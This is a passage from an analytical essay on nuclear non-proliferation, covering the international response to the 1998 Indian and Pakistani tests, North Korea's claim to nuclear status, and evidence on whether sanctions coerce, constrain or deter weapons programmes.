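Vajpayee replied to the resolution in the upper house of parliament on 8 June. In the speech, reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *India & Pakistan Nuclear Tests* (1998), he said that the demand for no more tests was redundant because India had already stopped. He refused outright to end the nuclear and missile programmes, which he called a matter for India's own judgement of its security. In the Indian Embassy's *Government of India's response to the P-5's Joint Communique* (1998), his government had already blamed a "deeply flawed and discriminatory" system for legitimising the weapons of a few countries, some of them in India's neighbourhood.

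Pakistan's ambassador to the UN said that the issue for his country was "one of security, and not of status". He noted that India had claimed to be the sixth nuclear-weapon state, and asked whether the Council wanted Pakistan to make the same claim. He also objected that states which had never signed a treaty could not be made to follow it, and that the five were using the resolution to legitimise their own arsenals. Albright had anticipated this complaint in Geneva, where she said that the five were defending their principles and not their privileges. They were defending both, since a rule against new nuclear powers can make everyone safer while also benefiting the existing ones.

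The G8 foreign ministers, meeting in London on 12 June, repeated that the tests did not change the treaty's definition of a nuclear-weapon state. They also agreed to work for a postponement of World Bank and similar loans to the two countries, except loans for basic human needs, and to treat any other country that tested in the same way. Russia joined in, although it had objected to economic sanctions six days earlier. India's foreign ministry answered the next day that the leading industrial economies were "offering homilies" when they should be considering its proposals. In their *Joint Statement on South Asia* of 27 June (Public Papers of the Presidents, 1998), the United States and China promised to keep working together on the issue, despite their disagreements over nuclear exports.

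A month after the resolution, Secretary-General Kofi Annan reported on how far India and Pakistan had complied. His *Letter dated 8 July 1998 from the Secretary-General* (United Nations, 1998) lists a moratorium on tests by each country and promises not to export sensitive technology. Both were also willing to negotiate a ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in bombs. But firing continued across the line dividing Kashmir, neither government had agreed to join the NPT or the test ban, and India had not found it possible to receive Annan's envoy. Pakistan assumed that both countries had already begun turning their devices into usable weapons.

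Nonrecognition does not explain even this partial compliance. India had declared its moratorium before the Geneva meeting, and its scientists said that their five tests had given them the data they needed for weapons of different sizes. The promises on exports mostly restated existing policy. Pakistan's promise meant little, because the network run by A. Q. Khan, the country's leading nuclear scientist, was selling enrichment technology abroad at the time.

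The label can also affect what a state has to accept in a later treaty. According to the report, Pakistan wanted to know whether India would enter the talks on fissile material as a nuclear-weapon or a non-nuclear-weapon state, because the obligations would differ.

### The end of the sanctions and the exemption of 2008

Several governments backed their criticism with penalties. American sanctions, automatic under US law, ended most non-humanitarian aid, stopped arms sales and government-backed credit, and required Washington to oppose many development loans. Japan, a major donor to both countries, suspended new grants and loans except for humanitarian aid. Australia suspended non-humanitarian aid and official visits.

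The sanctions hurt Pakistan more, because it was already short of foreign currency. India raised about four billion dollars that August by selling bonds to Indians living abroad. The US Congress soon began to loosen the restrictions. It first eased them for farm exports, whose American sellers stood to lose business, and then let the president waive most of the others. Washington also opened a long series of talks with New Delhi. By December Vajpayee was reporting on them to parliament, as recorded in the Rajya Sabha's *Bilateral Talks with United States* (1998).

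President George W. Bush lifted the remaining test-related sanctions on India and Pakistan on 22 September 2001, eleven days after the attacks on New York and Washington, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Japan followed in October. Neither India nor Pakistan had signed the test ban or joined the NPT, and both still had their weapons. They had kept to their moratoriums, but the Security Council had asked for much more.

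The refusal of status outlasted the sanctions. At their 2000 review conference, the NPT's members declared that the 1998 tests did not confer nuclear-weapon status "or any special status whatsoever", although India gained something very like a special status in 2008.

In 1992 the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed not to sell reactors or nuclear fuel to any country outside the five recognised nuclear-weapon states unless it put all its nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. India could not do this without giving up its weapons programme. In July 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a way around the rule. India would separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, place the civilian ones under safeguards, continue its moratorium on nuclear testing and tighten its export controls. In return, the United States would change its own law and ask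 the other suppliers for an exemption.

The suppliers agreed on 6 September 2008. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had held out for stricter conditions but gave way after India publicly repeated its promise not to test. India had undertaken to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and could keep the others for military use. Critics pointed out that once India could import fuel for its civilian reactors, it would have more of its own uranium left for bombs.

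Supporters of the exemption argued that it brought more reactors under inspection and gave India a reason to behave responsibly, and that India had never broken the NPT because it had never signed it. These are fair arguments for the deal, but they do not show that the policy of 1998 worked. The suppliers did not call India a nuclear-weapon state, and its legal position under the treaty did not change. But India could now keep its weapons and also buy foreign reactors and fuel, which had been one of the main practical advantages of being one of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states.

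### North Korea's claim

Unlike India, North Korea promised not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the NPT in 1985. It announced its withdrawal in January 2003, but the other parties have never agreed on whether that withdrawal was valid. If it was, North Korea is now outside the treaty, like India; otherwise it is still a member and in clear violation. Either way, it does not qualify as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, because it first tested in October 2006, almost forty years after the cut-off date.

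Within a week of North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions in Resolution 1718 and recalled that North Korea could not have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT. China and Russia voted for the resolution and for others in the years that followed. North Korea described itself as a nuclear-armed state in its constitution in 2012. In 2022 it passed a law on the use of its nuclear weapons, and its leader, Kim Jong Un, declared its nuclear status irreversible.

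Russia has since moved furthest from the old position. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in September 2024 that denuclearisation had lost its meaning for North Korea and was a closed issue. On a visit to North Korea in July 2025, he said Russia understood why the country had developed nuclear weapons. By then North Korea had sent shells and soldiers for Russia's war against Ukraine, which is the most obvious reason for the change.

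China has mostly stopped mentioning the denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula. Official Chinese accounts of Xi Jinping's meetings with Kim in 2018 and 2019 mentioned it. The account of their September 2025 meeting did not, and a Chinese white paper on arms control that November left out the usual support for it. An omission is weaker evidence than a statement, and China has not said that it accepts North Korea's claim. But diplomats draft such texts carefully, so the change was probably deliberate.

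US President Donald Trump called North Korea a "nuclear power" on the day he returned to office in January 2025, and he has used similar words since. His officials said the goal was still complete denuclearisation, and a joint American and South Korean document repeated that goal in November. "Nuclear power" is an everyday description, not a category in the NPT, so Trump's words had no legal effect. They may still have mattered politically, because South Korea and Japan worry that Washington will settle for limits on the missiles that can reach America and leave shorter-range ones unrestricted.

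None of these changes in wording can make North Korea a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. The 2026 Review Conference, which opened in New York in April, could not do so either, because changing the treaty's definition requires an amendment. Review conferences work by consensus, so a single government can keep a renewed refusal to grant North Korea that status out of the final document.

There is a reasonable case for discussing limits on North Korea's weapons without first insisting that it give them up. This need not grant it the status it claims, since Albright took much the same approach to India and Pakistan in 1998. But Kim appears to want more than talks. In September 2025 he said he was ready to meet the Americans if they dropped their demand for denuclearisation, so he evidently sees some value in having his weapons accepted.

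### Does withholding the status discourage testing?

Nonrecognition should discourage testing if the state values the status, the governments refusing to recognize it stay united, and other states can see that testing does not earn it. India's experience weakly supports each of these assumptions.

Nonrecognition can stop a test only if the state values the status more than the weapon, and India never showed any sign that it did. It had known for thirty years that the treaty's definition excluded it. India clearly cared about its standing, though. Vajpayee chose to claim the status in parliament, and he may have insisted that nobody else could grant it in order to pre-empt a refusal. India also kept asking for a permanent seat on the Security Council and applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. Pakistan tested mainly because India had, and the threat of nonrecognition was unlikely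 to dissuade it.

The refusing governments agreed on the wording of their refusal but on little else. No major power has proposed changing the treaty's definition for India. But in June 1998, about two weeks after voting for Resolution 1172, Russia signed an agreement to build two reactors there. It argued that the suppliers' later rule did not apply because the deal dated from 1988. Albright had warned governments in Geneva against rushing to take contracts while others were "willing to take the heat". Yet the United States itself later led the campaign for India's exemption, largely because it wanted India as a partner against a rising China. In 2010 President Barack Obama also backed a permanent Security Council seat for India, twelve years after Albright had ruled one out for countries that disregarded international norms.

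It is harder to tell whether nonrecognition discouraged other states from testing. Only North Korea has carried out a first nuclear test since 1998, but very few countries were close to testing. Most of those that could have built a bomb had an American security guarantee, a promise under the NPT or a fear of sanctions to hold them back. Nonrecognition may have added a little to these reasons, but there is no good way to measure how much.

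Pakistan asked for an exemption like India's and did not get it, although China has continued to build reactors there. A government considering a test could conclude from India's case that it would not gain the formal status but could negotiate for the privileges after ten years or so. It would also have to ask whether it was as large as India, as useful to the United States and as good at keeping its promises.

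## Sanctions: coercion, constraint and signalling

Sanctions go further than statements or nonrecognition because they deprive the target of things such as trade, money or technology. The governments that penalised India and Pakistan in 1998 acted mostly under their own laws and ended their sanctions within about three years. The Security Council imposed much heavier and far longer-lasting sanctions on Iraq and North Korea. Iraq never rebuilt the weapons it had to give up, but North Korea carried out six nuclear tests. Civilians suffered in both countries, though it is hard to say how much sanctions contributed.

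### Three purposes

A government that imposes sanctions may want to coerce the target into changing its policy, constrain it by making a forbidden activity slower or more expensive, or signal that the target has broken a norm. *UN Targeted Sanctions* (United Nations University, 2017) includes all three purposes in its definition. A ban on selling a country centrifuge parts is mainly a constraint, because it hampers the programme whether or not the government changes its policy. A ban on buying its coal is mainly coercive, although it also leaves the government with less to spend on weapons. A travel ban on a general restricts him slightly but mostly signals disapproval to others.

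The Security Council usually pursues several purposes at once when it imposes sanctions. Biersteker (2015), in *UN sanctions and peace negotiations*, judged from the texts of the Council's sanctions resolutions that coercion was the main purpose of nearly 60 per cent of them. But when the Council sanctioned Al-Qaida after September 2001, it made no specific demands of the group's leaders and mainly tried to cut off their money.

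Governments also impose sanctions to show that they have responded. One chapter of the book that Davenport reviewed in 2025 treats this as a separate objective from deterrence, constraint and coercion. Sanctions almost always achieve this objective, so achieving it is a poor test of whether they affect the target.

### From a resolution to a bank

UN sanctions begin with a Security Council resolution under Article 41 of the Charter. In Resolution 1718 of October 2006, the Council barred all states from supplying North Korea with heavy weapons, luxury goods and items useful for nuclear weapons or missiles. It also ordered states to freeze the assets of people and firms involved in North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes, but the resolution did not name any.

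Security Council Resolution 1718 left the choice of sanctions targets to a committee of all fifteen Council members. The committee adds people, firms and ships to a list, corrects the entries and grants exemptions, such as for aid deliveries. It works by consensus, so any member, including an elected one, can keep a name off the list. The committee did not agree on its first names until April 2009, two and a half years after the resolution.

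In June 2009 the Council created a panel of experts to help the committee. The Secretary-General appointed specialists in fields such as customs, finance and missile technology. They tracked ships, examined seized cargo, asked governments and companies for records, and wrote regular reports. Millar, Lopez and colleagues (2020) note in *From Crisis to Opportunity* that these reports exposed elaborate smuggling networks. The panel could not punish anyone, but it gave governments evidence for proposing new names for the sanctions list.

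A resolution binds governments but not the banks and shipping companies that handle the trade. Each government therefore has to put the Council's decisions into its own law, usually by making it an offence to deal with anyone on the list. Banks then screen their customers and payments with software, freeze any that match and report them to the authorities. Many Korean names have several spellings in Latin letters, so screening depends heavily on the aliases, birth dates and passport numbers on the list. The committee amended one entry on 13 November 2026, and the UN Secretariat emailed the change to governments, regional organisations and private recipients three days later, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

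Sanctions can be enforced too broadly or too weakly. Banks risk heavy fines for handling forbidden payments and earn little from lawful ones to a sanctioned country, so many refuse even the lawful ones, including payments for food and medicine. In other countries, the government may not enforce its own sanctions law, and the UN cannot prosecute companies that break it.

### Counting successes

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott produced the best-known estimate of how often sanctions work. They examined 115 cases from 1914 to 1990 and counted 40 successes, or about one in three. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender got what it wanted and one for how much sanctions contributed, and multiplied them. A product of at least 9 counted as a success, which required at least a 3 on each scale. A 3 for contribution meant only a "modest" one, so a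 case could count as a success even if a war or a coup was the main cause of the outcome.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes and accepted five. He asked whether the target had conceded a significant part of the sender's demands, whether it did so after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and whether anything else explained the concession better. Of the other 35 cases, he concluded that 18 were decided by force or the threat of force, 8 involved no real concession, 6 were trade disputes, and 3 could not be settled. Rhodesia is one of the 18. White rule ended there in 1979 after fourteen years of sanctions, but Pape attributes this to guerrillas who by then had bases in Mozambique. One of the eight cases without a real concession involved nuclear technology. Taiwan promised the United States that it would stop reprocessing nuclear fuel but,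 by Pape's account, carried on.

Pape's third test is hard to pass because UN sanctions are rarely used alone. Biersteker found that diplomacy accompanied them 97 per cent of the time and military force 55 per cent of the time. Sanctions could therefore help quite often and still almost never be the best single explanation of the outcome. The test is reasonable for Pape's purpose, which was to find out what sanctions achieve on their own. The original study tested whether they contribute, which is more useful for a government that intends to apply several kinds of pressure. Elliott defended the study in the same journal, and Pape replied in 1998 in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

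Later estimates of how often sanctions succeed have mostly stayed near one in three. Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg enlarged the study to 174 cases for the third edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), and Biersteker cites that edition for a success rate of about a third. *When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), a paper from the American think tank CNAS, puts the academic consensus at about 40 per cent, but it defines success as only "some meaningful" change in behaviour.

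The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than fifty scholars and officials, judged each purpose separately. It divided the 23 UN sanctions regimes of 1991 to 2014 into 63 episodes, starting a new one when the measures or their main purpose changed. Biersteker, one of its directors, reports these results:

| Purpose | Effective | Mixed | Ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 10% | 10% | 80% |
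| Constrain | 27% | 17% | 56% |
| Signal | 27% | 30% | 43% |

Elsewhere in the paper he gives 25.4 per cent for signalling, but the difference is one episode. Biersteker and Bergeijk argue that a sanction that fails to coerce is not necessarily a failed policy, because it may buy time for a settlement or discourage other states. This is fair if the governments wanted those results from the start. If governments can name these aims after coercion has failed, no sanctions policy could ever count as a failure.

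The consortium studied seven sanctions episodes aimed mainly at non-proliferation, all against Iran or North Korea, and found none effective at coercing, constraining or signalling. The sample is small, and the data end before the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and the harshest measures against North Korea. Even so, the result makes it unwise to assume that the general 27 per cent success rate for constraint applies to a nuclear programme.

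In *The Right Tool for the Job*, Petrovics compared states seeking nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2012, year by year. She counted a programme as rolled back if the state closed or scaled down plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel, and as expanded if it opened or enlarged them. States under nuclear sanctions rolled back their programmes in 6.25 per cent of observations and expanded them in 16.35 per cent. Without such sanctions, the figures were 9.13 and 14.37 per cent.

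These raw frequencies are slightly worse for states under sanctions, but they offer little evidence that sanctions make programmes grow, and none that sanctions usually reverse them. Only 208 of the observations involve a state under sanctions, and 13 of those were roll-backs. At the rate for states without sanctions, there would have been about 19, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Governments also tend to sanction the most determined programmes.

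These studies largely miss the states that never started a programme because they feared sanctions. This selection effect makes sanctions look less effective than they are.

### Iraq, 1991 to 2003

The Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out the following February, but the Council kept the embargo and gave it a new purpose. In Resolution 687 of April 1991, it required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear weapons programme and all missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. Inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN commission were to check that it had done so, after which the Council would lift the ban on Iraqi exports.

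Iraq hid what it could and admitted only in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. The inspectors nevertheless destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons and dismantled the nuclear programme. They left in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and did not return until November 2002. The two countries invaded in March 2003, claiming that Iraq still had banned weapons. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up to find them, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had no significant stockpiles and had not restarted its nuclear programme. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein wanted to be able to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended.

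The policy therefore constrained Iraq without changing what Saddam wanted. The inspectors destroyed existing weapons, while the embargo made it hard to replace them, partly because the UN controlled most of Iraq's oil income after 1996. Millar and colleagues credit sanctions with helping to persuade Saddam to accept inspections and the border with Kuwait, but they argue that Washington's insistence on removing him obstructed normal relations. Military pressure also contributed, since Iraq had lost a war, and American and British aircraft patrolled much of its airspace. Trade restrictions alone would probably not have achieved as much.

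Iraqi civilians suffered severely. The embargo allowed medicine and, on humanitarian grounds, food, but Iraq had paid for both with money from oil, which it could no longer sell. The bombing in 1991 had also wrecked power stations and water plants, and repairs required imported parts. That year Iraq rejected a UN offer to let it sell some oil under supervision and use the money for supplies. A similar scheme, known as oil-for-food, began only in December 1996. Government rations kept most people from starving but also made them dependent on Saddam for food.

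The best-known estimate of the deaths comes from UNICEF, the UN children's agency. After surveys in 1999, it calculated that half a million fewer children under five would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as it had in the 1980s. This figure includes the effects of the war, the uprisings that followed and the government's policies, so it would not measure the effect of sanctions alone even if the data were sound.

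The data are also in doubt. Surveys after the 2003 invasion found no comparable jump in child deaths during the 1990s, and in 2017 Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli of the London School of Economics argued that the Iraqi government had manipulated the 1999 survey. Mothers in the later surveys may have left out some deaths because they had to recall them from many years before. But those surveys produced broadly similar results, and the government had an obvious motive to exaggerate in 1999. The true number was probably far below half a million. The evidence of malnutrition and ruined livelihoods does not depend on the 1999 survey.

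The suffering in Iraq led the Security Council to change the kind of sanctions it uses. It last imposed a new comprehensive embargo in 1994, on Haiti, according to Biersteker. Since then it has relied on targeted sanctions, such as asset freezes, travel bans, arms embargoes and bans on particular commodities. These usually harm civilians less, but the consortium still found humanitarian harm in 39 per cent of its episodes. It also found more corruption and crime in 69 per cent and stronger authoritarian rule in 54 per cent. Smuggling becomes more profitable under sanctions, and an authoritarian government can shift the losses onto its opponents.

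Sanctions that governments impose without the UN may now do more harm than UN sanctions. In *The Lancet Global Health* in 2025, Francisco Rodríguez and two colleagues compared death rates in 152 countries over five decades. They linked unilateral sanctions, especially American ones, to more than half a million deaths a year, but found no clear effect from UN sanctions. The total is uncertain because their method cannot completely separate the effects of sanctions from those of the wars and economic crises that often accompany them.

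### North Korea since 2006

The UN Security Council's first sanctions on North Korea, in 2006, covered weapons, the technology to make them and luxuries for the elite. The Council added financial restrictions and cargo inspections after the nuclear tests of 2009 and 2013 but left most ordinary trade alone. In 2016 North Korea tested two more nuclear devices, and in 2017 it tested a much more powerful one and its first intercontinental missiles. The Council responded with a series of resolutions, from 2270 in March 2016 to 2397 in December 2017, that banned the country's main exports, including coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and limited its imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. They also required other states to send North Korean workers home within two years. By then the sanctions were closer to a general embargo than to the original targeted measures.

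Sanctions clearly hurt North Korea, whose recorded exports fell by more than 80 per cent in 2018. Millar and colleagues note that when Kim Jong Un met President Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, he made sanctions relief his main demand and reportedly offered to make his pause in nuclear and long-range missile tests permanent. The offer suggests that the sanctions had some coercive force, although Kim did not offer to give up his weapons. Davenport reports that sanctions are most likely to change a state's behaviour in their first two and a half years. The Hanoi meeting, fourteen months after Resolution 2397, fits that pattern, but it ended without an agreement.

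In January 2020 North Korea closed its borders to keep out COVID-19. The closure reduced trade even more than sanctions had, but the government kept working on its weapons. If it could put up with losses on that scale for several years, it was unlikely to give up its nuclear weapons to avoid the smaller losses from sanctions.

The sanctions also harmed people with no part in the weapons programme. The ban on textile exports hit factories that mostly employed women, and aid agencies had to wait for exemptions and struggled to find banks that would transfer their money. No reliable estimate of the resulting deaths or hunger exists, because the government publishes few statistics, the border closure also caused shortages, and foreign aid workers left during the pandemic.

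In Resolution 2397, which China and Russia supported in 2017, the Council had also agreed to cut the oil limit further if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea did so in March 2022, and the United States proposed the cut two months later. Thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the draft, the first time either had vetoed sanctions on North Korea.

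### Monitoring without the expert panel

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel's mandate, while China abstained, according to tportal's *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*. The panel disbanded at the end of April after fifteen years. Russia was receiving North Korean arms for its war in Ukraine, in breach of the sanctions, so it had an interest in ending the investigations. The sanctions have no expiry date, and the 1718 Committee still keeps its list, but the committee no longer has its own investigators.

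In October 2024, eleven governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) as a replacement outside the UN. They are the United States, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The team's first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. North Korea called the team a "bogus group" with no legal standing, according to TRT World's *N Korea slams monitoring group's report on its military cooperation with Russia*. The second report, in October 2025, covered hacking and North Korean IT workers who earn money abroad.

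The latest report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), appeared on 16 September 2026. The team estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 North Koreans are working abroad in at least 17 countries, almost seven years after the deadline for sending them home. They earned between $450 million and $800 million for their government in 2025, and the state takes 80 to 90 per cent of their wages. China has 20,000 to 70,000 of the workers and Russia has 15,000 to 30,000. All other countries together have less than 2 per cent. Some of the workers in Russia hold student visas, and some build military drones.

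These ranges are wide, and news reports can make them look more certain than they are. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026), for instance, cites around 100,000 workers, the top of the range. The team relies on its member governments and public sources, and acknowledges that it could not independently verify all the media reports it used. It did notify 35 countries before publication and included replies that contained new, substantive information.

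All of the team's members support the sanctions, whereas the UN panel also had Chinese and Russian experts. The team's findings will therefore probably persuade fewer of the governments that distrust Washington. But the team can accuse the Chinese and Russian governments without needing the agreement of experts from those countries.

In a statement that accompanied the September report and was reprinted in Tulsa Today's *North Korea Slave Labor Trade* (2026), the eleven governments urged the Security Council to restore the panel, though Russia could use its veto again. On 28 October they and the European Union again called for denuclearisation. The US Treasury sanctioned ten people and one organisation the same day for helping North Korean IT workers, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea, US, partners reaffirm N. Korea denuclearization goal, back sanctions enforcement* (2026). Korea JoongAng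 Daily's *North Korea calls U.S.-led sanctions push a 'strategic failure'* quotes North Korea's reply three days later that sanctions would "never work", which it would presumably say whether or not they were working.

### North Korea's arsenal without sanctions

In early 2025 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that North Korea had about 50 nuclear warheads and enough fissile material for up to 40 more. The growth of this arsenal shows that sanctions failed to coerce North Korea, but not whether they constrained the programme, because that depends on how large the arsenal would have been without them. Nobody can observe that, but there is some evidence on what the programme needed and how far sanctions restricted it.

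The number of warheads North Korea can build depends mainly on its supply of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. It mines its own uranium, and by 2006 it had a reactor, a plant for extracting plutonium and centrifuge technology from A. Q. Khan's network. The sanctions came too late to deny it any of these. They probably made some imported parts for its enrichment plants slower and more expensive to get, but in November 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment hall.

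Sanctions may have slowed the missile programme more, since it relied on foreign electronics, special materials and heavy vehicles. Russia's recent help offers a rough test, because if North Korean missiles improve much faster with Russian technology, the earlier restrictions had probably been holding them back. The monitoring team reported in 2025 that Russia had passed on data from missile strikes in Ukraine, which helped North Korea improve its missiles' guidance. But an improvement that came from combat data is weak evidence about the effect of bans on parts.

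The export bans also cost North Korea a great deal of money. Its recorded exports fell from nearly $3 billion in 2016 to less than $300 million in 2018. The government has made up part of the loss with workers' wages and stolen cryptocurrency. It would no doubt have spent some of the missing income on weapons, but it gives weapons priority over almost everything else, so civilians and civilian industry probably bore most of the loss.

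On this evidence, without the Council's sanctions North Korea would probably have somewhat more warheads and better missiles today, or would have reached its present position a few years sooner. It would almost certainly have nuclear weapons either way, since it tested its first device before Resolution 1718. The longest halt in its plutonium production began in 1994 and lasted about eight years. North Korea was under no UN sanctions when it agreed to that halt, in return for energy supplies and a promise of better relations with the United States. It was under UN sanctions when it shut down its reactor again in 2007, but it again did so in return for energy aid.

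## Deterring a programme before it starts

The Security Council sanctioned North Korea to make its government give up a nuclear programme it had spent decades building. Sanctions may work better if governments threaten them earlier, while a state is still deciding whether to start a programme. It is hard to tell when such threats have worked, because a state that decides against building a bomb rarely announces that it considered one.

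### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence uses a threat to persuade a state not to start something, while compellence uses pressure to persuade it to stop or undo something it has begun. The economist Thomas Schelling, who drew this distinction in the 1960s, pointed out that a government can make a deterrent threat and then wait, but to compel, it usually has to set a deadline and start doing harm.

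Compellence is also harder for the target to accept. Its leaders have to back down in public and face resistance from scientists and generals whose careers depend on the programme, whereas a state that has been deterred can say it never wanted the weapon. In practice, compellence and deterrence overlap because a weapons programme has many steps, and the same threat can press a state to close one plant while deterring it from building the next.

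### The decision to start

A government that weighs costs against benefits will start a programme if

p × V > C + q × S

where p is the chance that the programme succeeds, V is the value of the capability, C is the cost of the programme, q is the chance of sanctions and S is the damage they would do.

Suppose a bomb is worth 100 to a government, the programme would cost 30 and the chance of success is one half. The expected benefit is 50, so without any threat the government starts the programme. Now suppose another state threatens sanctions that would cost the government 40. If the government puts the chance of sanctions at one in four, its total expected costs rise to 40 and it still starts. If it puts the chance at three in four, they rise to 60 and it does not. The sanctions are equally severe in both cases, and only the government's estimate of their likelihood differs. A government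 that trades little with the threatening state might lose only 10, and it would start even if it were certain of being punished.

Pressure that would have deterred the first government from starting may fail to stop it later. Suppose that after a few years it has spent 20 of the 30 and raised its chance of success to 70 per cent. Continuing is now worth 70, and the remaining cost is 10. Even if it is certain to face sanctions costing 40, its total further cost is only 50, so it continues.

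The chance of sanctions depends on whether other states discover the programme and whether they then act. The political scientist Nicholas Miller applies this reasoning to civilian nuclear power in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He argues that a country with power reactors has more of the skills it needs for a bomb, but it also attracts more scrutiny and has more to lose if foreign suppliers cut it off.

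A threat deters only if the state can avoid the penalty by not starting a programme. Miller stresses this condition in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) and says people often overlook it. If the government in the example thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of being sanctioned whatever it does, starting a programme raises that chance by only 25 percentage points. The threat then adds 10 to the expected cost of starting, so the government goes ahead.

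The rule is useful for predicting which states a threat should deter, even though no cabinet calculates this way and nobody can measure what a bomb is worth to a frightened government. A threat should deter the states that would lose most from sanctions and expect them to be imposed.

### Why the visible cases mislead

In a hypothetical group of 20 states interested in a bomb, the threat of sanctions deters 14. The other six go ahead, the sender imposes sanctions on them, and one gives up. Counting only imposed sanctions gives one success in six cases, or 17 per cent, although threats and sanctions together stopped 15 of the 20 states. This selection effect arises because the six that went ahead wanted the weapon most or had least to lose, so sanctions were always likely to fail against them.

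In *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of Miller's work by other scholars, Matthew Fuhrmann of Texas A&M University compares this to speeding. Judging whether traffic laws work requires looking at the drivers who keep to the limit as well as the tickets issued.

This argument is easy to abuse, because some of the 14 states might have lost interest anyway. If nine would have lost interest, threats and sanctions stopped six of the 11 states that would otherwise have gone ahead, or 55 per cent. If all 14 would have, the true rate is the same as the visible one, 17 per cent. The six visible cases look the same either way, so a believer in sanctions can always claim hidden successes. A fair test has to compare states that had a lot to lose with states that had little, both before and after the threat became believable.

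### The Symington and Glenn amendments

A change in American law in the 1970s makes this comparison possible. Until then, presidents mostly decided case by case how hard to press a country interested in nuclear weapons, and an ally could hope that Washington needed it too much to punish it. India's nuclear explosion in 1974 alarmed Congress, which began to write penalties into law.

Material for a bomb can be made by enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. The Symington amendment of 1976 cut off American economic and military aid to any country that supplied or received technology for either process without accepting IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. The Glenn amendment of 1977 was stricter about reprocessing, and a country that imported the technology could lose its aid even if it accepted safeguards. It also penalised any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers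 that exploded a nuclear device. Congress later made that penalty harsher and almost impossible to avoid, which left President Clinton little choice but to impose sanctions on India and Pakistan after their nuclear tests in 1998.

These laws made punishment the default, so a president now had to justify sparing an ally rather than punishing one. The triggers were acts that intelligence agencies could hope to detect, such as buying a reprocessing plant, so nobody had to prove that a government intended to build a bomb. But a country that received no American aid or weapons had little to lose directly.

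Presidents could also waive most of the penalties. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in April 1979 because the country was secretly building an enrichment plant. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan's help to get weapons to the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Congress allowed a waiver, and Pakistan received a six-year aid package worth $3.2 billion while it continued its nuclear work. Other governments would have learned that the United States could drop the penalties when it had a more pressing need, though few could count on being as useful as Pakistan was then.

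### Before and after the late 1970s

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) compares the periods before and after the change in American policy. Miller analysed a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, assembled a data set of American sanctions against nuclear programmes, and conducted case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He reasoned that dependence on the United States should have discouraged states from starting a programme only once they believed the threat of sanctions. States could depend on the United States through trade, economic and military aid, or American troops on their soil.

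The results fitted this prediction. After the late 1970s, states that depended heavily on the United States were less likely to seek nuclear weapons, and only fairly isolated governments did so. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile written when he taught there, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only Iran and Iraq began one after that. Neither depended much on the United States. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) concluded that the threat of sanctions largely accounts for the decline.

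A drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. If programmes had kept starting at the old rate of about 11 every twenty years, the probability of two or fewer in the next twenty would be roughly one in a thousand. The drop alone does not show what caused it, but its concentration among the states that had most to lose from American sanctions is stronger evidence that sanctions were a deterrent.

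The counts also depend on when a programme is judged to have begun, which scholars have to infer from purchases, budgets and later confessions because governments do not publish the date. A widely used data set by Sonali Singh and Christopher Way dates Argentina's and Brazil's pursuit of the bomb from 1978, just after the new laws. There are so few cases that moving these two to before the laws would matter. Syria was apparently building a secret reactor when Israel bombed the site in 2007. Its case falls outside Miller's period but fits his pattern, since Syria had little American trade or aid to lose.

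Miller found that sanctions did not generally halt programmes already under way. In his 2018 book's version of the analysis, they succeeded in 3 of 22 cases (14 per cent). The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977–78 and North Korea since 2002. According to Highsmith (2023), recent American experience with nuclear sanctions comes from Iran, Iraq and North Korea. One would expect such targets to remain if the threat of sanctions had already deterred the states most exposed to it.

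Miller also explains why imposed sanctions occasionally work. A government may have started its programme expecting no penalty, or a milder one than it got, and it may reverse its decision once it learns how severe the penalty is. He puts South Korea and Taiwan in the first group, because both began before the laws of the 1970s, and Iran and Iraq in the second, because they faced sanctions from many countries instead of only America.

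### Taiwan

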